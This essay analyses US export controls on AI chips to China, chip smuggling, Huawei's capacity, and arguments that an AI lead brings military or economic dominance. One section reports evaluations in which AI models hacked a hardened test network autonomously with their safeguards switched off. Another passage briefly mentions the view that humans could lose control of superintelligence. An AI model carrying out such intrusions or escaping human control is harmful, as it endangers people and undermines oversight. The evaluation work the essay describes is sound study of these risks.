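Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued the opposite to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, saying that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Programmers adapt their software to the chips they have, so a company that uses Nvidia's chips has a reason to buy the next generation from Nvidia too. A company that has moved to Huawei has already adapted its software. It may stay with Huawei even if American chips are better,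 and its foreign customers may follow. Sales to China would also help fund Nvidia's research with money that would otherwise go to its main Chinese competitor.

Before the controls, China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue, so Huang has a financial interest in this argument, but that does not make it wrong. In the same statement, he accepts some limits, saying that the United States should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country.

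Part of the Trump administration agreed with Nvidia in December 2025. McGuire reports that the H200 decision came partly from concern that Huawei was becoming a viable competitor, in which case withholding Nvidia's chips would achieve less. The government also had a financial interest because it was promised a share of the proceeds. The administration was still divided in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

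### The case for selling within a cap

In April 2026 Phillips-Robins and Tan argued for selling China chips up to a limit that protects America's total lead. Phillips-Robins, one of the Carnegie Endowment authors whose paper on democratic coalitions came up earlier, advised Biden's commerce secretary and so also has a past in export policy. The attraction of a cap is that the United States could collect revenue and keep some Chinese customers without giving up its advantage. A cap of this kind follows from a simple calculation:

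chips China may buy = (American stock ÷ chosen ratio) − what China already has or will make

Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one. Over the next year, the American stock doubles to 18 and China makes 0.3 units itself, which brings it to 1.3. If Washington wants to stay at least eight times ahead, China can have at most 18 ÷ 8 = 2.25 units, so American companies could sell it 0.95. Those sales would nearly double China's original stock, but the American lead would shrink only from 9:1 to 8:1.

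A cap is hard to set because Washington doesn't know how many chips China has. If China secretly holds another half unit of smuggled chips, the permitted sales fall from 0.95 to 0.45. The absolute number of chips also matters, as well as the ratio. The ratio is a fair guide to how many AI agents the two countries could set against each other, but a single very large training run needs a certain number of chips however many the Americans own. McGuire's fear of enormous Chinese data centres would therefore apply even under a well-designed cap.

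The limit in the January 2026 rule is much cruder. It compares sales of one product in China with sales of the same product in the United States, without counting anything else either country owns. As American customers move on to newer chips, the permitted sales of the old one in China shrink. But if BIS extended the same 50% limit to every new chip, China could still buy half as much new computing power as the United States.

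### The case for building without American chips

The best argument for Beijing's preference for domestic chips is that Washington keeps changing its export rules. A Chinese company that planned its data centres around American chips would have had to change its plans in 2022, again in 2023, and once more when the H200 became available. Any delivery under the January 2026 licences could be its last. Huawei's chips are worse, but no foreign government can stop their sale inside China, and each purchase helps pay for the next generation.

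Doing without American chips hurts Chinese AI developers. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint. Its researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC gain from a protected market, while DeepSeek or Alibaba would probably do better with H200s, at least for the next few years. The Chinese government has sided with the chipmakers. It has its own interest in a domestic supply chain, which would make it much harder for the United States to pressure China in a crisis over Taiwan or anything else.

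### The November 2026 rule

By late 2026 the largest legal gap in the American controls was rental. Exporters needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company anywhere in the world, but the company could rent the same chips in someone else's data centre. On 19 November 2026 BIS moved to close that gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect immediately. BIS calls ordinary AI chips "super intelligence semiconductors" because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use.

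The rule controls remote access by licensing chip shipments. Anyone shipping advanced chips to a data centre, wherever it is, now needs a licence if they know that it will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS decides applications case by case. The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later takes on a large Chinese customer, the new rental contract can count as a controlled transfer even though no chip has moved, and whoever makes the change needs a licence.

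"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 2,000 × 8 = 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. Using the earlier round numbers for inference, 750 chips could run about 7,500 agents. That is useful to a company, but 750 is less than 1% of the 100,000 chips in the example of a frontier training run. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share work as one network, so operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several sites.

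Data centres that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to keep their Chinese customers. Those that continue serving them without one "face future export restrictions". The official text applies the deadline to these existing services, although some news reports apply it to pending chip sales. The penalty should deter an operator that plans to expand more than one that already has all the chips it needs for several years.

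BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, so online retailers and social media companies can keep renting chips for that purpose. The exception looks hard to police, since a customer can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model. BIS requires data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers, but to apply the exception they would also have to know what those customers run.

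The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS says chips sent to these countries are more likely than normal to end up elsewhere. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, which gives companies such as Amazon and Microsoft an advantage over local competitors. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and a worse status under American export rules generally.

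The rule also makes two smaller changes. Foundries and packaging companies now have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for certain foreign designers is not a restricted AI chip. This should make it harder for a Chinese-controlled company to design its own chip and have it made abroad. BIS also formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

The Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote and directed the rule issued in BIS's name, according to the announcement from BIS (2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a CFR fellow who had never come across another such case. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of past rentals contestable. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

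The rule affected trade quickly. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, according to press reports cited in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans on hold. Singapore's government said it was studying the details, and *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) warned that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom. *No Red Flags* points out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

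### Responses in Beijing and Congress

China's foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" the day after BIS released them, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry named a specific measure. Xinhua and Global Times are both state-owned, so their reports are good evidence of the official line but not of what Beijing will do.

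The timing gave China some leverage. Stan (2026) notes in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* that Xi Jinping was to meet Trump in Shenzhen within days, and that a deadline on a minerals deal was approaching. American manufacturers depend on Chinese minerals much as Chinese AI developers depend on American chips. China's protest is consistent with its refusal to buy H200s, because Beijing can want its companies to depend less on American chips and still object when Washington cuts them off before Huawei is ready to supply them.

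Both parties in Congress wanted to go further. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026, with three chip measures in it, and that the House could vote on it that week. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), from a news aggregator citing Bloomberg, identifies the three. As first introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales, and the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location. The Match Act would press allies to adopt the same controls on chipmaking machines as the United States. If these measures become law, a president will have much less freedom to sell chips to China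 than Trump had in December 2025.

### How much computing power Huawei can produce

Whether withholding chips from China works depends first on what chips it can make itself. McGuire compared Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans, multiplying each chip's performance by the number the company might make. Estimates of Huawei's output varied widely, so McGuire used a middle scenario and a high one with twice as many chips.

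| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, middle scenario | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high scenario | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high scenario | 5% | 4% | 2% |

The 5% and 2% figures often quoted as CFR's estimate come from the high scenario. In the middle scenario, Huawei's output falls from under 3% of Nvidia's to 1% by 2027. Huawei loses ground even though it makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. The best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025, and McGuire expects that ratio to reach seventeen in the second half of 2027. The new chips Huawei planned for 2026 were slower than the one it already sold.

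These forecasts date from December 2025 and depend on both companies keeping to their plans. They understate China's computing power by leaving out its other chip designers, and America's by leaving out Google's and Amazon's chips. If DeepSeek's test of the 910C is typical, peak performance also overstates how well Huawei's chips perform in practice. Accounting for all this could perhaps raise the 2% figure to 5%, which would still leave China short of computing power, but is unlikely to raise it to 50%.

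The small output does not prove that export controls caused the shortage. American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones. McGuire attributes this mainly to the lack of chips for Chinese companies to buy, but they also have less AI revenue to justify the spending. The best evidence that controls matter is Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory, whose export the United States restricted in December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could have as many as 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but only enough memory to finish 200,000 to 300,000 chips, so memory, rather than money or demand, was evidently the constraint.

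### How many restricted chips reach China

Smuggling weakens denial. Nanos and colleagues say that SemiAnalysis's data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. At 1.4 gigawatts per million H100s, that is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The number would be about twice as high if the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the chips, not cooling and other equipment, and higher still if many of the chips are recent. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up a third of China's real total, which implies about 850,000 on top of the recorded 1.7 million. The two estimates are of the same order of magnitude, and some of the difference could be growth, since SemiAnalysis's is later.

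SemiAnalysis's public evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Taiwan records exports by destination, while China records imports by where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server that arrives through a third country appears only in the Chinese figures. Many of these servers could be ordinary models that anyone may sell to China, so Nanos and colleagues look at prices. Servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each in 2026, far more than an ordinary server costs. From such figures, they estimate the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more for the year.

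This is good evidence that a large trade exists but weaker evidence of its size. Trade statistics never match perfectly, as Nanos and colleagues acknowledge, and the customs category mixes AI servers with others in proportions that an average price can't show. The $11 billion also accounts for much less than 1.5 gigawatts. At $400,000 each, it would buy 27,500 servers, which would need about 0.44 gigawatts if each had eight one-kilowatt chips and the buildings doubled the total. The rest of the estimate must come from earlier years, other routes or SemiAnalysis's private sources, which outsiders can't check. SemiAnalysis also sells this data to subscribers, so it gains when people take the problem seriously.

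Huang's Senate testimony leaves little doubt that chips are being smuggled into China. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang told the committee's chairman that smugglers were, regrettably, getting computers with Nvidia chips into the country. It was the first time he had acknowledged this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The admission is more credible because Nvidia gains nothing from it, but Huang gave no figure for how much is smuggled.

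Huang denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. Senators were especially interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that reportedly made deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Some of those chips may have gone to China. Huang had also had a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials suspect the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, but China denies the allegation. Huang told the committee that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

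Even the higher estimates of smuggling leave China far behind. If smuggling added 1.1 million H100-equivalents to the recorded 1.7 million, an American lead of nine to one would shrink to about five and a half to one. Smuggling on that scale would be serious, and it would undermine any cap based on China's official stock, but China would have gained far more computing power from the three million H200s in McGuire's example.

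### Whether controls speed up China's own industry

The main objection to denial is that it backfires. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei the money and practice to improve. Chinese toolmakers and memory companies also get customers who would otherwise have bought from ASML or SK Hynix. There are signs of this. CXMT more than doubled its share of the general memory market in a year, and Chinese companies are developing lithography machines that they had little commercial reason to build while Chinese chipmakers could buy from ASML.

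It is hard to tell how much of this the controls caused. China had set targets for making its own chips years before October 2022, and it might have spent nearly as much without the controls. McGuire's figures show that Huawei is far behind now, but not whether it would be further behind if Nvidia had kept selling to China.

The objection also conflates two policies with different effects. Banning AI chip sales to China raises demand for Chinese chips, while banning sales of chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory limits how many China can make. With both bans in force, Huawei has more orders than it can fill, so extra orders add little to its output. McGuire similarly points out that SMIC has had to stay with a generation of manufacturing technology that Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. Under these conditions, selling H200s to China would do little to slow Huawei, because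 Chinese companies would still want every chip it could make.

Events after January 2026 also count against the idea that sales would keep China dependent. Washington offered a chip far better than anything Huawei made, and China mostly turned it down. A government that already protects its chipmakers from available imports will not stop because more are offered. Nvidia could reply that the offer came too late, after three years of controls had convinced Beijing that it could not trust American suppliers. That is plausible, but if so, selling now would not repair the damage.

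The backfire argument becomes stronger over a longer period. Huawei's shortage of machines and memory is temporary if Chinese suppliers learn to make both. The controls would then have given those suppliers a large home market just as they became able to serve it, and Nvidia would struggle to regain that market. If extreme ultraviolet machines are three to five years from mass production in China, as Li judged, this shift could begin around 2030. Supporters of denial can accept this and still think the policy worthwhile if they believe the next few years will decide who leads in AI. Someone who expects the competition to last for decades has much more reason to worry about what Huawei will be making in 2035.

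## The case that superintelligence brings military dominance

Some people think the next few years will decide the competition because they expect superintelligence to settle it by force or the threat of force. The best-known version of this argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner expects states with superintelligence to completely dominate states without it, and concludes that the United States must develop it first. Many people in technology and government read the series, according to pimpale, and President Trump's daughter Ivanka recommended it publicly.

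### The argument step by step

1. A state with superintelligence has billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones. They take military technology through a century of progress in less than ten years.
2. AI also solves robotics. Robot factories multiply quickly, so the state can build its new weapons in enormous numbers. Aschenbrenner suggests millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.
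3. Within a few years, armed forces without superintelligence are hopelessly outclassed. They face crippling cyberattacks, robot armies and weapons of mass destruction a thousand times as powerful as today's.
4. The leader can even destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival uses them. Better sensors find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones sabotage them, and interceptors stop any missiles that get off the ground.
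5. A lead of one to three years is therefore decisive. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it very quickly, a lead of a few months could be enough.

Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction could slow progress, but argues that a decisive advantage does not require godlike inventions. Pimpale similarly argues that an early superintelligence would probably develop weapons people can already foresee, the kind they might otherwise expect in 20 to 50 years, before anything stranger.

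A lead is worth more when technology moves faster. If a century of progress fits into ten years, a lead of two or three years is worth about 20 or 30 years of ordinary military progress. The same is true of production. If a leader doubles its output of drones every six months and a rival follows the same path two years later, the leader always makes 16 times as many.

At the same pace, a three-month lead is worth only two and a half years of ordinary progress, and the leader makes only about 1.4 times as many drones. For a lead of months to bring dominance, the intelligence explosion would therefore have to be much faster, or the leader would need a weapon that doesn't require new factories. Aschenbrenner suggests several such weapons: hacking that shuts down a rival's forces, small drone swarms that threaten every opposing leader with instant death, and advanced biological weapons. *Strong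 Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, describes another possibility, an AI-driven conflict whose worst damage is to a society's cohesion and shared sense of reality.

Against China or Russia, the whole argument depends on neutralising nuclear weapons, because the United States does not control a country that can still destroy American cities, however outdated that country's army is. As a real-world example, Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, "99%" of which Israel and its allies intercepted. Stopping a large nuclear arsenal would be far harder, and whether superintelligence could do it is a separate technical question.

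The argument also assumes that the state can control its superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls views like Aschenbrenner's the "dominance doctrine" and contrasts them with an "extinction doctrine". Supporters of the extinction doctrine expect much the same pace of progress but think humans will lose control of superintelligence, so the two camps can draw opposite conclusions about whether a state should want to be first.

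### What the Gulf War shows

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly matched or outnumbered the American-led coalition in troops, tanks and guns. Its soldiers also had plenty of time to dig in, and an attacker normally needs three to five times the manpower to dislodge an entrenched defender. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which included guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights with a longer range at night and in dust storms.

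Technology must explain a good part of the hundred-to-one ratio in tank losses. But the 100-hour ground war came after more than five weeks of bombing, which had cut many Iraqi units off from their supplies and commanders. Iraq's army was worn out from eight years of war with Iran, and many of its conscripts surrendered as soon as they could. The coalition's troops were generally much better trained, and Iraq let them assemble in Saudi Arabia for months almost undisturbed. The open desert gave Iraqi tanks few places to hide. The same weapons would probably have achieved less against a fresher, more skilful army in forests or cities.

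Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition aimed only to get it out of Kuwait. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. When the United States tried to decide who governed a country, in Vietnam, Afghanistan and later Iraq, its technological lead was not enough. Mateusz, who wrote about decisive advantages for the research group Convergence Analysis, counts all three wars as failures. The Gulf War is good evidence that better technology can destroy an army in open battle, but weak evidence that it lets one state dominate another.

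The comparison is also weak because the coalition's best weapons were not new in 1991. The American M1 tank had been in service for about ten years and the F-117 stealth aircraft for about eight, so crews knew them well and engineers had fixed many of their faults. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, a generation of weapons might last only a year or two. AI systems might learn to use new weapons much faster than human crews, but they would still have to find out what goes wrong in battle.

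### Strategic monopoly and the coalition of democracies

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is a paper by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. It uses the term "strategic monopoly" for the position of a state whose superintelligence lets it reshape world affairs on its own terms. The paper suggests that if only one state had superintelligence, it might overpower the others as completely as the Spanish conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs. As in the Gulf War, technology was not the only reason for the Spanish victory. The Spanish also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population.

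They describe as large an advantage as Aschenbrenner does, but they are less sure that anyone would get it. Where Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence "will" give a decisive advantage, they mostly write "could" or "might". They also allow for a smaller advantage, "subnuclear dominance", meaning superiority in everything short of nuclear war. A state with this advantage could win a conventional war or a contest in cyberspace but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation.

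They also disagree with Aschenbrenner about what to do. Although the advantage could be enormous, they advise against a bid for monopoly, mainly because rivals who saw it coming would have reason to sabotage it or attack first. In a conversation published by Lawfare, Hendrycks added that an American crash programme no longer looked like a robust plan, because nobody could assume that one country would have a substantial lead.

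Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more political argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He recommends an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI and uses it to achieve "robust military superiority". The coalition would also offer to share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support. Mateusz notes that advocates of racing rarely explain how a state would turn its lead into lasting influence, but treats Amodei as a partial exception.

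Military superiority is less than the ability to disarm any opponent, and Amodei's stated aim is largely defensive. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he describes democracies becoming too strong for autocracies to undermine, conquer or sabotage. He says they "may be able" to turn their AI superiority into a durable advantage, which could "optimistically" lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War. Amodei claims less than Aschenbrenner about how the coalition would fare in a war, but his claim about how long its advantage could last is very ambitious. He has a commercial interest in the strategy, since his company would supply some of the AI.

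In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei puts more emphasis on the dangers than before and doubts whether existing social and political systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic opponents. That limit would presumably rule out some of the weapons on Aschenbrenner's list, such as drones that threaten the families of enemy officials. Aschenbrenner also worries about misuse, but mainly by dictators, who could use obedient robot police and soldiers to make their rule permanent.

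### Why a long lead is supposed to buy safety

Aschenbrenner wants a long lead for safety as well as for victory. Developers may need to slow down during an intelligence explosion, perhaps for six months, to make sure they can trust and control their systems. They may also need to use much of their computing power for safety research. A country with a two-year lead could pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but a country with a two-month lead would fall four months behind, so it would probably not pause.

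A treaty could in principle let both sides slow down together, but Aschenbrenner considers this fanciful. If a few months' lead can decide the outcome, each side can gain a great deal by cheating and knows that the other can too. He would rather the United States wait to negotiate until it is clear that it will win. It would then offer China and others a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, in return for accepting rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous AI. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries got help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for giving up the bomb.

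This is a reasonable case for preferring a long lead to a short one, but it doesn't show that a leader would use its lead to improve safety. A government that believes a few months can be decisive will be reluctant to give up six months, especially if it is unsure how far behind its rival is. Washington can't count the chips in China with much confidence, and a secret AI project would be even harder to judge from outside. The leader's companies might also object to a pause that their safety researchers wanted.

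### What hacking tests show

Supporters of the argument have much better evidence about hacking now than in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without human help. The institute's earlier test networks contained a weak path for models to find. Zero Energy has no such path, and the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

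These results lend some support to the claim that a lead of months could matter. In April, the institute reported the first model to complete an attack on its small, weakly defended network. By November, OpenAI had two models that could reliably break into a hardened one. If two states had tried to break into Zero Energy, one with GPT-5.6 Sol and the other with GPT-6 Astra, only the second would have succeeded.

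The results also bear on automated weapons research, because the models worked somewhat like researchers. They guessed where a weakness might be, tested the guess, and wrote or fixed the software they needed, which the institute had not observed on its earlier networks. But hacking is unusually easy to research this way, because a model can often test a new attack in minutes, while engineers have to build and fire a new missile to test it.

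The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A government could probably get a version without safeguards, so that condition matters little here. The lack of defenders matters more, because armed forces watch their important networks, and 15 hours would give them time to notice an intruder and disconnect the machines.

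Results on real products are more mixed. OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cyber capability, and the institute says its results support that rating. OpenAI says a model can reach this level by, for example, finding unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and building working attacks on them without human help. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test on real software and hardware, the earlier model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest category, "Elite". A major power's nuclear command system is probably closer to that category than an ordinary company network is.

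Outside the laboratory, attackers have so far used AI mainly to carry out familiar kinds of attack faster. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that an official at the centre thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. That would help a leading state strike first, but it would also help a rival with a somewhat weaker model strike back, and the leader can't dominate a rival that can still do it serious harm.

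### AI targeting in the Iran war

Supporters can also point to the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). This supports the idea that AI can help one side outclass another, because an air force that chooses targets faster can hit more of them before the enemy moves or hides them. But the AI helped people use existing weapons and did not invent new ones or make them in bulk, so the war did not test the steps about automated research and robot factories.

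One strike, however, killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press accounts citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Whatever the cause, a faster targeting system does more damage than a slower one when its information is wrong. A state trying to find all of a rival's hidden missile launchers would depend far more heavily on its information, because it could not risk missing one.

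Iran was already much weaker in the air than its attackers, so it is hard to tell how much AI added to the result. It also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

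## The case that the leader outgrows everyone else economically

A state that leads in AI might come to dominate the others without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. This could happen if its economy outgrew theirs for so long that they became too small to compete. Tom Davidson tentatively makes this case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), leaving aside whether other countries would use force to prevent it.

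### Growth that speeds up

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them doesn't change. If American output is eight times British output and both double, the ratio is still eight to one.

Davidson expects this to change once AI can do all cognitive work and robots can do all physical work. Today a country can invest its output in more machines but not directly in more workers, and extra machines are worth less and less when there is nobody to run them. With AI and robots, a country could build its labour force. More output would pay for more labour, which would produce more output, and some of that labour would do research that makes the rest more productive. The economy would then grow faster as it got larger, which economists call superexponential growth. Davidson illustrates it with this equation:

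Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is a country's starting output, and Y(t) is its output after t years. Under this equation, an economy's growth rate is always k times its current output, so the constant k sets how strongly size raises growth. If k is 0.001, an economy with an output of 30 starts out growing at 3% a year, and one with an output of 20 starts at 2%.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
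|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 43 | 25 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 6 |
| 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 51 |

Most of the divergence comes in the last few years. A few months later, the larger economy's output becomes infinite under the equation, so the equation can describe a real economy only until energy, materials or the limits of technology slow growth.

The smaller economy in the table follows the same path as the larger one, always about 17 years behind. That is a modest delay when output doubles every 30 years. If growth eventually levelled off at one doubling every two years, 17 years would span more than eight doublings, and the larger economy would be over 300 times the size of the smaller one.

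One country can outgrow the rest only if growth becomes extremely fast. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years. Davidson estimates that physical capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) would double about once a year just after AGI, and thinks AI systems and factories could eventually double in weeks.

### Whether AI would speed growth up this much

Most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much, as Davidson acknowledges. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a RAND report, reviews the research on both sides. Rich countries grow mainly through new ideas from researchers. In many fields, each researcher now makes less progress than in the past, so countries need more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. Copying AI researchers would remove the limit on the number of researchers. But experiments would still take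 time, and some stages of research might still need people. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones concluded that such bottlenecks could cap growth even if AI automated much of research.

Tasks that AI can't do or speed up can limit economic growth. Suppose people spend a tenth of their working time on such tasks, and the economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. When AI takes over the other nine tenths, everyone can move to the remaining tasks, so output can rise tenfold but no further, however good the AI becomes. So output and labour can keep increasing each other only if AI and robots do nearly everything.

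Sytsma's model compares an economy in which AI only assists people with one in which AI agents can replace them. From 2025 to 2045, the economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average and ends up about 3.6 times as large. The median difference is only 2.6 points; the average is higher because a minority of simulations have explosive growth. When agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, the growth advantage reaches 25 points or more by 2045.

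Sytsma's figures give some idea of how much a lead might matter, although Sytsma was not comparing rival countries. If one country had agents and another had only assistive AI for 20 years, a steady advantage of 2.6 percentage points in annual growth would multiply the ratio of the first country's economy to the second's by about 1.7. An advantage of 25 points would increase that ratio dozens of times over. The argument for economic dominance depends on the larger advantage, and on the second country being unable to get agents of its own.

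### Trade, self-sufficiency, copying and precedent

One of Davidson's four objections is that countries trade, so the economy that matters is the whole trading bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the other three quarters could grow as a single economy and outgrow it. A country needs more than half of world output to stop trading with the rest of the world and still outgrow it.

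Davidson finds it plausible that AI would raise the United States' share of world output above half. Britain's share rose about eightfold around the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise in US output relative to the rest of the world's would give the United States about 70%. The comparison is loose, since Britain's rise took centuries and never brought its share near half.

Davidson also points out that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output between them. At market prices, their combined share is only about 50.5%, with the United States at 25%, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. If the comparison allows for lower prices in poorer countries, the American share is only about 15% and the bloc is well short of half.

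The second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with over half of world output would keep that share, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It could also reduce its dependence on other countries gradually, or get better terms by threatening to stop trading.

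This reply assumes that the break hurts both sides equally. A leader whose growth depends on new chips could lose far more than a third if the firms that make chipmaking machines and memory were on the other side. The reply is stronger for a bloc that includes the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan than for the United States alone.

Davidson finds the third objection, technology diffusion, the most convincing. Others can copy technology that the leader has to discover. When OpenAI announced o1, it included a graph showing that performance rose as the model used more computing power to answer. The announcement made such systems much easier to reproduce, and DeepSeek soon did so. A rival can also distil any model that is for sale and take apart any robot or phone it manages to buy.

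To stop American AI from helping foreign industry, the United States would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. In Davidson's example, American AI could design new robots, but most of the world's factories, machines and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would earn the most by telling German workers how to build the robots in Germany. The robots would then build more robots there. If several American companies competed for the work, the German factory owners might keep most of the gains. If Washington banned such sales, American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese AI.

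Copying also takes time, which weakens the objection. If the leader brought out better robots every month and a rival needed a year to copy one, the rival would always be building obsolete robots. But a rival with AI nearly as good as the leader's could copy much faster than people can today. The leader could best protect its lead by keeping its best AI to itself, but that would also cost its AI companies more than any other step.

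The last objection Davidson considers is that people might refuse to join a bloc if they foresee that some of its members could later outgrow the rest. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of output, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Nothing then stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the other 25. Davidson doubts that this would deter countries united by an ideology such as democracy, since a smaller group would have no similar reason to break away. A single country also has a government that can stop part of its economy from splitting off.

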